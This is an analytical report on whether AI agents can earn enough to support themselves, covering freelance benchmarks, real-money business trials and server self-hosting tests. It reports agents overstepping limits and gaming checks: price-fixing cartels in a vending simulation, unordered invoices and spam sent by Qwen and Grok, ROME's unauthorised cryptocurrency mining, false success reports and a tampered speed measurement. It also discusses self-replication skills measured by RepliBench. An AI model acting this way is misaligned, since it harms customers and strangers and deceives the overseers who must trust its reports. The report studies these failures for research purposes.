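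Six projects are weak evidence, though. Because RLI's mean price is so far above its median, a small random sample of projects will usually have an average price below the mean. The July models also succeeded about as often on long projects as on short ones, and longer projects generally cost more. The total price of the projects that Fable 5 completed would show whether newer models still complete mainly cheap projects.

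An agent with a positive expected profit could still run out of money before earning it. If attempts succeed independently, Fable 5 has an 18 percent chance of spending up to $1,500 on ten jobs and earning nothing. Opus 4.8 has a 42 percent chance of earning nothing from ten jobs, after spending up to $500.

### Choosing jobs, cutting costs and keeping a reputation

An agent in business could refuse unsuitable work, which the benchmark doesn't allow. In a hypothetical split, Fable 5's overall success rate of 15.8 percent could come from succeeding 60 percent of the time on one-fifth of the jobs and just under 5 percent of the time on the rest. If it took only the jobs it was good at, its break-even price would fall from $949 to $250. Success rates do differ between types of work, and choosing jobs well could raise an agent's income more than a moderately better model would.

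The break-even price falls in proportion to the inference cost of an attempt. Halving that cost would lower it to about $475 for Fable 5 and $300 for Opus 4.8, both still above the median price of $200. To break even on a typical small job without being selective, an attempt would have to cost less than $32 with Fable 5 and less than $17 with Opus 4.8.

Rejected work lowers an agent's ratings, which can make new jobs harder to win. The freelancers behind RLI had an average of 89 jobs on their records. Over that many jobs, an agent with Fable 5's acceptance rate would satisfy about 14 clients and disappoint the other 75. If each proposal costs $2 to prepare and submit, an agent that wins one job in ten spends $20 on proposals for each job it wins, which raises Fable 5's break-even price to $1,076. If bad ratings reduce the win rate to one in fifty, the agent spends $100 on proposals for each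 job it wins, and the break-even price rises to $1,582.

Holding back bad work protects the agent's reputation but doesn't recover the money spent producing it. It also requires the agent to recognise bad work, which the Center's automated judge often failed to do. A quick check before the expensive part of the job would be worth more, if the agent could predict failure that early.

### Why wouldn't the buyer use the model directly?

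Anyone can rent Fable 5 or Opus 4.8, including the agent's potential clients. A buyer who would otherwise pay a professional *P* can try the model first for *C*. With probability 1 − *a* the attempt fails, and the buyer still has to hire the professional. Trying the model first saves money if

*C* + (1 − *a*)*P* < *P*, which simplifies to *C* < *aP*.

The agent profits under exactly the same condition. So wherever it could profit at the professional's price, the buyer could expect to save the same amount by running the model without the agent.

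This leaves out the buyer's time and assumes the buyer gets results as good as the agent's. An agent can charge for saving the buyer trouble or for getting better results. But anyone with the same model and a similar scaffold can offer the same service, and starting another copy costs very little. Competition between agents would therefore tend to push prices down towards costs.

*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) found signs that buyers are already making this switch. It uses payment records from Ramp, an expense-management company where Stevens is a director, for firms that bought from Upwork, Fiverr and similar marketplaces before ChatGPT appeared. More than half of those that bought freelance work in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on it in the same quarter of 2025. For each dollar they cut from marketplace spending, the firms that had depended most on freelancers spent about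 3 cents more on OpenAI and Anthropic, and the next most dependent group spent 30 cents more.

Three cents is probably too low as the cost of replacing a dollar's worth of freelance work. The figure leaves out AI from Google and Microsoft and the wages of employees who use the tools. The firms in the most dependent group had also spent unusually heavily on freelancers late in 2021, so part of the later fall may have been a return to normal. Some firms may have stopped wanting the work. Even at 30 cents per dollar, however, a buyer would replace a $632.60 job with about $190 of AI, far less than either model's break-even price. Firms presumably started with the jobs that AI does easily, which are the jobs a selective agent would want.

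The agent would also compete with people who use the same models. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) covers 30 platform freelancers in Bangladesh. Twenty-one used generative AI for work, including 10 of the 11 in design and media. One designer said AI takes at most 15 minutes to make a logo that used to take three to five days.

A person can discard a bad draft and repair a promising one. Suppose a freelancer spends $50 running Opus 4.8 on an RLI project, then ten hours fixing the result. At $22 an hour, the average for RLI's professionals, the total is $270. An agent working alone with the same model would have to charge $600, because its income from one accepted project has to cover about 11 failures as well. Ten hours is a guess, but the freelancer would stay cheaper up to about 25 hours. The agent doesn't pay for rent or food, but at these acceptance rates its failures cost more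 than it saves.

### What has happened to demand

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, November 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on what clients still buy. It compares about 37,000 ChatGPT conversations with job posts on Upwork. Three of the six authors work for OpenAI and three for Upwork. Both companies benefit if AI and freelance work appear to grow together, because Upwork makes its money when clients hire freelancers and OpenAI sells the models that might replace them.

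For each of 63 categories of work, the researchers compared its share of ChatGPT use in late 2025 with its share of Upwork posts in early 2023. They then checked whether its share of Upwork posts had since risen or fallen. The result in 43 categories is consistent with ChatGPT replacing freelance work, as the category either lost share where ChatGPT use was relatively heavy or gained share where it was relatively light. Six other categories gained share despite heavy use, and 14 lost share despite light use.

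Content writing is the clearest case of apparent substitution. It made up 14.5 percent of the sampled conversations but about 1.3 percent of recent Upwork posts. Over two years, content-writing posts fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall. Video and animation grew by about a third relative to the rest of the marketplace.

Chin and colleagues emphasise that there is no simple substitution pattern, which is fair given the 20 exceptions, but two-thirds of the categories do follow one. Both measures divide by a category's share of posts in early 2023, so random errors in that share would push them in the same direction. They tended to move in opposite directions instead, which makes the pattern a little more convincing. Still, the comparison can't show that ChatGPT caused the changes, and the conversations came from individual consumer accounts, so the sample misses companies that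 use AI through business accounts or their own software.

Clients are posting fewer writing jobs, although writing is one of the things language models do best. Demand for video work has held up much better, but agents have struggled with it. Demand for programming is mixed. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, web development's share of Upwork posts fell by 1.98 percentage points, while mobile development's rose by 2.27.

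Small jobs, where an agent with no track record would normally start, are also getting scarcer. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business site, reports that Upwork's managers told investors AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. At least half of RLI's projects fall in that range. In the first half of 2026, entry-level job posts on Upwork fell by 29.3 percent, compared with 19.1 percent for all posts.

Chin and colleagues found that clients posted fixed budgets about 52 percent higher for AI-related jobs than for others, after adjusting for the type of work and the month. Raising RLI's mean price by that much would give $962, slightly above Fable 5's break-even price. But the AI-related jobs are probably larger, so an agent would probably have to spend more on each one. Posted hourly rates were only about 1.5 percent higher, while freelancers on hourly contracts worked about 41 percent more hours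 in the first 90 days. Some of the posts also ask freelancers to improve work that AI produced, and an agent with the same weaknesses would be poorly suited to that.

Lower-priced AI work is growing, but each job pays less. Upwork (2026) reports that new contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90 percent in a year while earnings per contract fell 13 percent. Many sellers offering similar output would produce this pattern.

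### Why some buyers might still pay

A finished product is worth more to many buyers than access to a model. A small business that wants one animation is unlikely to set up the software, graphics processor and critic that the July agents had. An agent can spread the cost of that setup over many jobs and may get better results than a client typing into a chat window. This is probably the best reason to expect a margin, though the margin shrinks as AI companies put the same tools into products anyone can use.

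A client who can't judge a floor plan would also have reason to pay someone to check it. An agent that checked such work reliably could charge a good deal, but current models judge it poorly.

An agent's speed is an advantage mainly over human sellers. The July agents had to finish within a day, while the professionals needed several working days on average, but a buyer who runs the model directly gets the result just as quickly.

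Some clients don't want to use AI themselves. Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown, argued in an interview that few businesses want to build critical things such as their website by prompting an AI (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026, *Upwork's CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers*). She said that 63 percent of clients call a lack of AI skills the main obstacle to their plans. Brown has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but many firms would plausibly rather hand over the whole problem. But she says they want people who combine technical skill with human judgement. A client who avoids AI out of distrust may also refuse to knowingly hire an AI agent, in which case the agent could get the job only by hiding that it is an AI.

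Brown also said that clients' own AI agents have started posting jobs on Upwork, so far without much success. The agents are looking for people to do tasks they can't complete themselves, so another agent built on a similar model would have little to offer them.

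## Trials with real money

Several companies have given AI agents real money and let them try to run a business. These trials include steps that benchmarks for paid work leave out, such as finding a buyer and collecting payment. Most of the agents lost money, and the ones that came closest to a steady profit had customers from the start.

An agent can also cover costs without selling anything, through donations, contest prizes, successful trades, or unauthorized use of other people's computers. Sales are better evidence that an agent can support itself, because a satisfied customer may come back and other people may want the same thing.

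### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI systems for safety, began with a simulation. In the current version, *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, orders by email, stocks the machine from storage and sets prices. The site costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers try to cheat, deliveries can be late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end, averaged over five runs.

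In late September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937. The margins of error run from about $1,000 to $2,000, so the two Claude models are effectively tied. GLM-5.3 made $8,164, which matters for an agent that would run its own model, because GLM-5.3's weights are open. All these agents multiplied their money many times over, but Andon Labs has calculated that a good strategy would make about $63,000, roughly four times the leading result.

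The balances leave out the cost of inference, which Andon Labs reports separately. A model writes 60 to 100 million tokens in a run. At an assumed price of $25 per million, the output alone would cost $1,500 to $2,500. The leading models would probably still make a profit, but a small one. Astra's gain of about $15,000 over a year is about $41 a day.

The simulation also provides the customers. The number who buy depends on the weekday, season, weather and price. The test covers purchasing, pricing and keeping track of a business over a long period, but not marketing, because the agent never has to persuade anyone to visit the machine.

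In another version, several agents run vending machines side by side. *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* (Futurism) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing agreement that raised bottled water to $3 and sent its rivals to expensive suppliers. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) recounts a July 2026 contest in which GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the other agents to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50. Sol then charged $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the lower price, Sol asked management to fine or disqualify it.

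Price-fixing is illegal in the United States, but agents in the simulation can profit from it without penalty. The instructions in Vending-Bench 2 state that only the final balance counts, and the management never intervened in the July contest. Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, has said that more ruthless models made more profit in tests, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Some of the simulated profit may therefore come from conduct that would get a real business into trouble.

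### The shop in Anthropic's office

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same kind of business in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* covers the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a shop made up of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad checkout for about a month. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack, an office messaging service. People at Andon Labs restocked the shop for an hourly fee. They also posed as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, whose email tool couldn't send real messages.

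The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800, according to *AI Runs the Store*. The steepest drop came when Claudius bought metal cubes, which had become a joke among the staff, and sold them for less than it had paid. One customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It offered a 25 percent discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

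Anthropic published the results of a second phase in December 2025, again under the title *Project Vend* (2025). Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5 ran the shop with better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, compare prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. New instructions also made it check cost and delivery time before quoting a price, which Anthropic counts among the most useful changes. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

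A second agent, which acted as chief executive, was less useful. The number of discounts fell by about 80 percent after it started, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. In one message it reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000, then misstated the difference by about $64.

The improvement was substantial, but people still did much of the work. They approved every purchase, delivered the goods, filled the shelves and got the agents out of trouble. Both agents were ready to fix a price for onions months in advance until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also had no authority to hire anyone, but offered someone $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage, to guard the shop. Anthropic charts the shop's profits but doesn't give a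 total or discuss the cost of inference.

Claudius also had unusually convenient customers. They worked in the building, could ask for products on Slack, and liked goods with their employer's name on them, such as the Anthropic stress ball, which was the most popular custom product. But their curiosity about AI cost Claudius money, because many of them enjoyed talking it into bad deals until the novelty eventually wore off.

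Journalists at the Wall Street Journal gave Claudius a much harder trial, which began in November 2025 and lasted three weeks, according to an account by one of them published in Globes, an Israeli business newspaper. Claudius had $1,000. At first a person approved each order, and later the agent could spend up to $80 at a time. The journalist stocked the machine herself. Nearly 70 colleagues bargained with Claudius, and one used more than 140 messages to convince it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. Claudius gave away almost all its stock, including a PlayStation 5, and lost more than $1,000.

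The journalists were trying to break the system, so their trial is weak evidence about ordinary trade. It does suggest that the profits in Anthropic's office depended partly on customers there having stopped trying to do the same. *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026) describes the company's next business experiment, a marketplace.

### A shop and a café open to the public

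In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop to the public. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month. It gave $100,000 and a corporate credit card to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude. Luna chose the products, prices and working hours of Andon Market and interviewed the staff. But Andon Labs formally employs the two full-time workers and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026).

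After five months, just over $60,000 of the money was left. By etailment's figures, the shop had taken in about $20,000 and spent about the same on AI alone, or roughly $133 a day for each. In the spring, Luna had estimated that the shop needed about $500 a day in sales to break even, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Bzh.life. Actual sales averaged about a quarter of that.

The real loss is probably larger than $40,000. If the budget fell by just under $40,000 while $20,000 came in, Luna spent nearly $60,000. Five months' rent would be $37,500, and adding $20,000 for AI brings the total to $57,500. That leaves at most $2,500 for stock, decoration and the wages of two full-time employees, so Andon Labs must have paid some of these costs from outside the budget. The loss is closer to $60,000 if the budget excludes the AI bill, and could be higher still if it excludes the wages.

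Few people came in. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon and had to buy a drink from Luna by telephone. A clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* magazine that two customers had visited in the first hour of his shift, and that both took free pins and stickers but bought nothing. Luna also priced some items badly, charging $48 for a book that normally costs $25.

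SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) predicted that most of the shop's income would come from tourists interested in AI, who might buy a mug or T-shirt with its logo. That seems plausible, and it makes the weak sales look worse. Newspapers around the world have written about the shop, giving it advertising that no ordinary new shop could afford. If the $133 a day includes sales to tourists, demand from other customers for what Luna stocks must be very low.

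The company's café in Stockholm, which an agent called Mona managed using Google's Gemini, also struggled. UNB's *AI agent runs experimental Stockholm café as experts raise concerns* gives its starting budget as more than $21,000. The café opened in mid-April and made more than $5,700 in sales in its first weeks, but Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that less than $5,000 of the budget remained. Much of the money had gone on setup, which any new café must pay for. A later summary, ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*, puts Gemini's loss at $6,000 before Andon Labs replaced it with GPT.

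A self-sustaining agent would be unwise to choose a shop or a café, because rent and wages are heavy costs that an internet business can avoid. Many shops and cafés run by people also lose money in their first months. Andon Labs says it runs the shop to learn what agents can't do. It also has a commercial interest in agents that run companies, since it offers a platform for them called Pion.

### Eight attempts on the internet

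Bottleneck Labs tested AI-run businesses that had no rent or staff. *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes how the company gave an agent called Saul a working iPhone app, GutCheck, and 24 hours to grow it. Saul had its own computer, an email address, $350 and unlimited tokens. It made some useful changes to the app, but the number of users rose only from 61 to 66, and the app brought in no new revenue.

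Saul spent most of the day looking for a way to reach people. It couldn't post on Reddit or Product Hunt, a site for new products, and login errors stopped it from advertising through Apple and Meta. It emailed the app's existing testers repeatedly. Its best piece of marketing was a notice on a patients' forum. Saul wrote to the forum's founder, who gave permission to promote the app there and posted the notice himself after a bot check blocked the agent.

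Saul changed the app's price six times in the last 12 hours and finally made it free. It also paid a testing service $99.50 to find 50 people to try the app, and set up the campaign to encourage them to buy it. If they had, the sales would have looked like income, but the agent would have been paying for its own revenue.

The company reported in its headline that Saul lost $447, but Saul's bank balance fell only from $350 to $250.50. That $99.50 drop equals the cost of the testers, which leaves $347.50 of the stated loss to explain. Most or all of it was probably inference. Bottleneck Labs counted inference along with other spending when it stated the losses of its next trial, and Saul read 320.7 million tokens. At that volume, $347.50 is $1.08 per million tokens, which would be reasonable if the provider charged a reduced rate for text that the scaffold had sent before. If inference does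 account for the $347.50, running the model cost three and a half times as much as everything Saul bought.

The next trial, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), gave seven models 72 hours each to start a business from scratch and make as much money as possible. Each model received a computer, an email address, $300 in a bank account and a way to take payments through Stripe. Together, the models spent about $360 on purchases and $2,800 on inference. They attracted 11 genuine visitors and no users. Their only income was $5 that Grok 4.5 paid to itself.

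Inference cost about $400 per agent, more than the $300 each had in the bank. If the agents had paid for it themselves, the average one would have run out of money after about two days, even though almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the trial. Muse slept for more than 40 hours in a row.

The agents that stayed busy did more harm. Grok 4.5 offered to rewrite people's CVs. It collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, and sent them so much email that one started a public thread to complain. Qwen 3.8 built a service that checks public software projects for problems. It sent free reports to the projects' owners, and when the email services cut it off, it used Stripe to send 50 strangers invoices totalling $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered. In its notes, it called invoices "a delivery mechanism I fully control", because Stripe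 emails them itself. Grok also invoiced people for work they hadn't ordered, for a total of $81. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents once it noticed, and cancelled the invoices.

Each model had only one run, and Qwen and Grok didn't get to finish theirs, so the results can't show which model is best at business. Three days is also a very short time to find a first customer. A person who started a website with no reputation or audience might well sell nothing in that time. Bottleneck Labs also benefits from a dramatic story, since its posts advertise its work and ask readers to sign up for news of the next experiment. But it published full records of the seven runs, so others can check its account.

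### Why the simulated profits are higher

GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both of Bottleneck Labs' trials and also has a score on Vending-Bench 2. In that simulation it turned $500 into $9,619 over a year, or about $25 a day in profit. At that rate it would have made about $100 during its four days with real money, but it made nothing. In the 72-hour trial it offered to repair web pages within two days, and the first 20 people it contacted didn't reply.

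These are different businesses, and four days may be an unlucky sample of a year. But the simulated agent begins with a machine on a street where people already buy drinks, while the real one began with no shop, no passers-by and no way to advertise on the main platforms. Project Vend falls between the two because it used real money but had customers in the building. Of these real businesses, only Project Vend, in its second phase, reached fairly regular profits.

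Costs differ just as much. The simulated site costs $2 a day, while Andon Market's rent is about $250 a day. Even Astra's simulated profit of $41 a day would cover less than a third of what Luna spent on inference. Vending-Bench scores are still useful for comparing how well models manage stock and remember their plans, but they are a poor guide to what an agent would earn.

### Agents that are told to earn their keep

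The agents on iLands need to earn much less, since an average one uses only about 23 cents' worth of computing a day. One of them, Pip, may have earned many times that amount. Newmoney reports that Pip emailed Henry Shevlin, a philosopher of AI at Cambridge University and Google DeepMind, on 9 September 2026 to ask for small paid jobs such as portraits or online research. Shevlin posted the email on X. One reader then gave Pip a job worth $20, and the next day another paid $50 for a description of what it is like to be an AI agent.

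If all $70 went towards computing, it would run an average agent for about ten months. Pip therefore comes closest in these trials to supporting itself through sales. However, this account comes from iLands, which subsidises its agents and built the system that lets them send email and hold credits.

Pip's customers were probably paying for the novelty. The buyer who spent $50 wanted an AI's account of being an AI, which only an AI could offer. The first job may have been ordinary work, but that buyer found Pip through a researcher's post about a strange email, and could have got a portrait or some research from a chatbot for less. As more agents send the same message, it will become less interesting and eventually a nuisance.

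That has already begun to happen. Newmoney, citing the journal *Nature*, reports that Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, received more than 50 such emails in one week. Most ended by asking for a donation or payment for some work, and he answered none of them. The platform now has about 80,000 active agents. If each still uses 23 cents' worth of computing a day, strangers would have to pay about $18,400 a day to support them all, which is more than a few viral posts can bring in.

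Automaton, the program that must pay for its servers from a cryptocurrency wallet, offers less evidence. Its creator called it the first AI that "earns its existence". According to Pplware, it can create products, launch websites and sell services, and a profitable copy can pay for another one, but Pplware gives no sales figures. It is unclear whether any copy has earned more than it spent, or what has happened to the project since its launch. Success would be easy to prove, because transactions on most cryptocurrency networks are public.

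### Money without a sale

In the November 2026 story about an agent whose owner had supposedly died, contest prizes reportedly brought in about $5 in 30 hours. According to OhmyNews, the contests were open to AI agents and included writing a chess program of at most four kilobytes and producing a guide to a video game. The developer had also told the models that they didn't need anyone's permission, and his software lets an agent set its own schedule and change its own code.

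If this one self-reported case is accurate, the agent found a suitable source of money, since entering a contest requires no advertising and often no reputation. If it kept earning at that rate, it would make about $120 a month. But contests end, and each agent can expect to win less as more agents enter.

Trading has a similar attraction, because an agent can trade without finding a customer. But its model calls can cost more than its trades earn. Blockport's *LLM 'inference tax' erodes retail Solana bot gains* repeats examples from a company called Agent37, in which an agent's model calls cost about $10 a day and its trades made about $2. Agent37 uses these figures to recommend cheaper models, so it may have chosen bad cases. The model also costs the same whether a trade is large or small, so a trader with 50 times as much money might profit from the same decisions, but an agent that starts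 with a few hundred dollars doesn't have that advantage.

An agent can also take resources without permission. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes ROME, an agent from a research group linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. During training, ROME used processors meant for that purpose to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing calculations for a currency network in exchange for coins. Nobody had told it to, and the researchers noticed only when a security system flagged unusual activity. They regard the behaviour as a side effect of their training method, which rewards successful results, and don't think ROME chose to make money.

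This kind of mining can look profitable because someone else pays for the processors and electricity. It is evidence that an agent can obtain money, but the income would stop once the owner of the processors noticed. ROME's researchers tightened its restrictions after they discovered the mining.

### Finding customers fails most often

An agent that supports itself by selling has to make something, find people who want it, and follow the law and the rules of the services it uses. Agents in the trials fail at these steps at very different rates.

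| Trial | Making or supplying the product | Finding customers | Judging what is permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | Worked, with people buying and stocking | Not tested: staff were the customers | Employees stopped an illegal contract and an underpaid job |
| Andon Market | Stocked a shop, with a poor choice of goods | Few visitors | People had to correct breaches of employment law |
| GutCheck app | Improved a working app | Five new users, no sales | Unwanted email and paid testers |
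| Seven new businesses | Several offered working services | 11 visitors, no users | At least two agents sent spam and false invoices |
| Pip on iLands | Reportedly sold two small jobs | Two buyers, after a viral post | Unwanted email, though less of it |

Agents failed to find customers in all eight of Bottleneck Labs' runs and did badly at it at Andon Market. Pip found customers only after a well-known researcher passed on its message. The agents had much less trouble making the product, but this may overstate their ability. Hardly anyone bought what the new businesses offered, so there were few buyers to complain about the quality, and the low acceptance rates on freelance projects suggest that many would have complained.

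Part of the difficulty lies outside the agents. Advertising platforms and forums try to keep bots out. Email is one of the few channels left, and thousands of other agents can use it too. A better model might write a better message, but that helps less when the recipient has already deleted many similar ones. More time would also help, as would an existing audience, which an agent's owner could provide but an agent on its own would have to build.

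Poor judgement about what is permitted comes second, and in Bottleneck Labs' trials it often followed from having no customers. Saul hired testers after failing to reach people in other ways. Qwen turned to invoices when it could no longer send email. The agents in Anthropic's office also made legal mistakes, but those came from eagerness to please and stopped when an employee corrected them.

The second failure is more dangerous for a self-sustaining agent. An agent with no sales can keep trying until its money runs out. Qwen still had access to a bank account and a working product when Bottleneck Labs shut it down over the invoices. If it had had no owner to shut it down, the email provider and the payment company could still have closed its accounts.

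## Renting, configuring and keeping servers

The companies that ran the business trials also supplied the agents' computers. A self-sustaining agent would have to find its own computers and replace them whenever a host fails or closes the agent's account. Most of this is ordinary system administration, and current agents do a lot of it well. But the main tests last between ten minutes and a few hours, so they provide little evidence about whether an agent could keep a server running for weeks.

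### What the work consists of

To open an account with a hosting company, an agent registers with an email address, gets past any bot check and adds a payment method. Some hosts also ask for a phone number or proof of identity. The company then issues an API token, a secret string of characters that lets a program order servers without going through the website.

Next the agent sets up a machine. It picks the memory, processors and operating system, creates a login key, closes the network ports it doesn't need and installs basic software. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) examines how agents can do this through a web portal, a command line, programming libraries, or configuration files from which the host builds the machine automatically. Configuration files suit an agent that may have to change hosts, because it can take them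 along and adapt them.

An agent that rents its model next copies over its scaffold and text files, stores the model provider's API token and starts the program. An agent that holds its own weights needs drivers for the graphics processors, a matching version of Nvidia's CUDA software, and an inference server, which is a program that loads the weights and answers requests. It also has to download the weights, which takes 70 minutes for a 525-gigabyte file at one gigabit per second.

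To keep the service running, the program has to restart after a crash or a reboot, and the agent must delete old logs before they fill the disk, install security updates, back up its memory and pay the bill. None of these tasks is difficult, but neglecting any of them for long enough can stop the server.

### RepliBench

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built RepliBench to measure the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. Its 20 tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing a staged identity check. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of them, which cover obtaining model weights and computing power, copying a model onto that computing power, and keeping access to it. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60 percent.

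On RepliBench, the five leading models of late 2025 did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at copying themselves onto machines and keeping access to them. Results in the business trials were nearly the reverse, probably because a simplified task can't reproduce the shortage of customers. RepliBench's high scores for obtaining money are therefore weak evidence that a model could earn a living. Its low scores for keeping access are more informative, because a model that struggles with the simplified task would probably struggle with the real one too.

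AISI warns that the tasks are simpler than the real actions, and considers current models unlikely to succeed outside controlled environments, where they would have to complete several steps in a row undetected. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could copy itself in the real world, or that it would try to. A self-sustaining agent might have an easier time than the one AISI has in mind, because if it paid its bills and broke no rules, it would not need to hide from anyone trying to remove it.

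AISI's figures cover models released up to October 2025. Several stronger models have appeared since, and newer tests of server work give a better idea of what they can do.

### Hosting that an agent can buy

PPC Land's *Cloudflare lets AI agents open accounts, buy domains and ship code* (2026) reports that on 30 April 2026 the hosting and network company Cloudflare announced a system, designed with Stripe, that lets agents become its customers. Two Cloudflare employees quoted in InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* (2026) explain that a coding agent needs an account, a way to pay and an API token before it can put an application online. Cloudflare says the new system lets an agent open an account, start a paid subscription, register a domain name and receive a token that lets it deploy code immediately.

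A person still has to start the process. According to Neowin's *AI agents can now provision Cloudflare on behalf of their users*, the user installs Stripe's command-line program, logs into Stripe, sets up a project and tells the agent what to build. The agent can then choose services from a catalogue, open the Cloudflare account, buy the domain and put the application online. Stripe gives the agent a payment token instead of the card number. By default, the agent can spend up to $100 a month with each provider, and the user can raise the limit.

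The agent is therefore spending on behalf of a customer whom Stripe already knows. This is sensible for an assistant, but it keeps the evidence at the second level. Still, an owner who logged in once and then forgot about the project could leave an agent with a working payment method. How long it would keep working depends on when the login and card expire and whether anyone reads the statements.

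Other payment tools are spreading. AISI classified more than 1,000 public connectors that give AI systems access to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new connectors let an AI carry out transactions as well as read data, with the sharpest rise in the final month. AISI relied on the publishers' descriptions and did not check that the connectors worked. An agent with a cryptocurrency wallet, such as Automaton, can pay without a card, but it has to find a host that accepts the currency.

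### Getting software to run on a new machine

*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a fresh machine on Google's cloud, a scientific paper and its code. Agents had between 10 and 60 minutes to get the code running in each of 51 tasks, which were based on work published between 2008 and 2025. The machines came without drivers for their graphics processors, and the agents could not use ready-made software packages called containers. Afterwards, a hidden program ran a small version of an experiment from the paper and checked the results.

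GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on 51.0 percent of the tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, on 47.1 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 27.5 percent, Grok 4.20 on 11.8 percent and GPT-5.4 Mini on 7.8 percent. On the machine-learning tasks, nearly all of which needed a graphics processor, GPT-5.3-Codex had about the same success rate as it did overall, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate was 32 percent.

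These scores probably understate how well an agent could move itself to a new server. It would be installing its own scaffold, which is recent, documented and familiar to it. Ten of the test's programs dated from 2011 to 2018 and had not been updated since 2020. To install one of them, a database system from 2011, GPT-5.3-Codex had to write a 52-line replacement for part of an old library and change eight other files.

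The way the agents failed is more worrying. In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent stopped on its own with time left, and in 60 of those it had reported success. In one case, GPT-5.3-Codex installed a method for adapting language models, tested it on a toy example and reported success, but the real experiment crashed immediately because a required library was missing. A person who hires an agent to install software can discover this and send the work back, but an agent moving to a new host might shut down its old server before discovering that the new one doesn't work.

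Containers make it easier to change hosts, because they bundle a program with the software it needs and run in much the same way on any machine. *FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 136 tasks that involved writing or repairing container configurations. The grading resembles a move to a new host. The agent submits only its configuration files, and the grader deletes the running system, rebuilds it from those files and checks that it works, so anything the agent fixed by hand on the live machine is lost.

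The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, completed 75.0 percent of the tasks, and the weakest completed 52.9 percent. In the most common type of failure, 110 of 313, the grader could build the system but it never became ready for use. On average, the models solved 82.0 percent of the repair tasks but only 51.3 percent of those requiring a new configuration. All seven models showed this gap, though it may partly reflect other differences between the two groups of tasks. An agent that kept a working set of files would mostly need the repair skill, at least after its first server.

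The seven models did not include the strongest available. In a small separate trial on earlier versions of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 11 of 12, and it later solved four of the ten tasks that none of the seven models had solved. One junior engineer directing Claude Sonnet 5 completed 23 of 25 tasks, compared with 18 for the model alone. Ding and colleagues point out that the engineer also had a better scaffold, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the person.

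### Serving a model

*InferenceBench* (2026) covers the extra work an agent would have if it held its own weights. Each agent had two hours and full control of a machine with one Nvidia H100 processor to make a small language model answer as fast as possible without losing more than 5 percent of its accuracy. The benchmark tested 15 combinations of model and scaffold, with 12 runs each.

Of the 180 runs, 117 (65 percent) ended with a valid server. Another 34 failed or never finished the accuracy check, and 18 left a server that didn't work. An AI judge disqualified the remaining 11 for breaking the rules. In one of those, the agent interfered with the speed measurement, producing a reading of 118 million tokens per second.

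Many agents got a good server running and then spoiled it. Claude Opus 4.6's final servers were on average 3.9 times as fast as a basic setup, but its best servers during the runs were 7.8 times as fast. Claude Opus 4.7 passed only 5 of its 12 runs, but it passed 11 when the researchers told it to change one thing at a time, write down the results and keep the last 15 minutes for checking. Giving agents eight hours instead of two didn't help, because they had more opportunity to break something.

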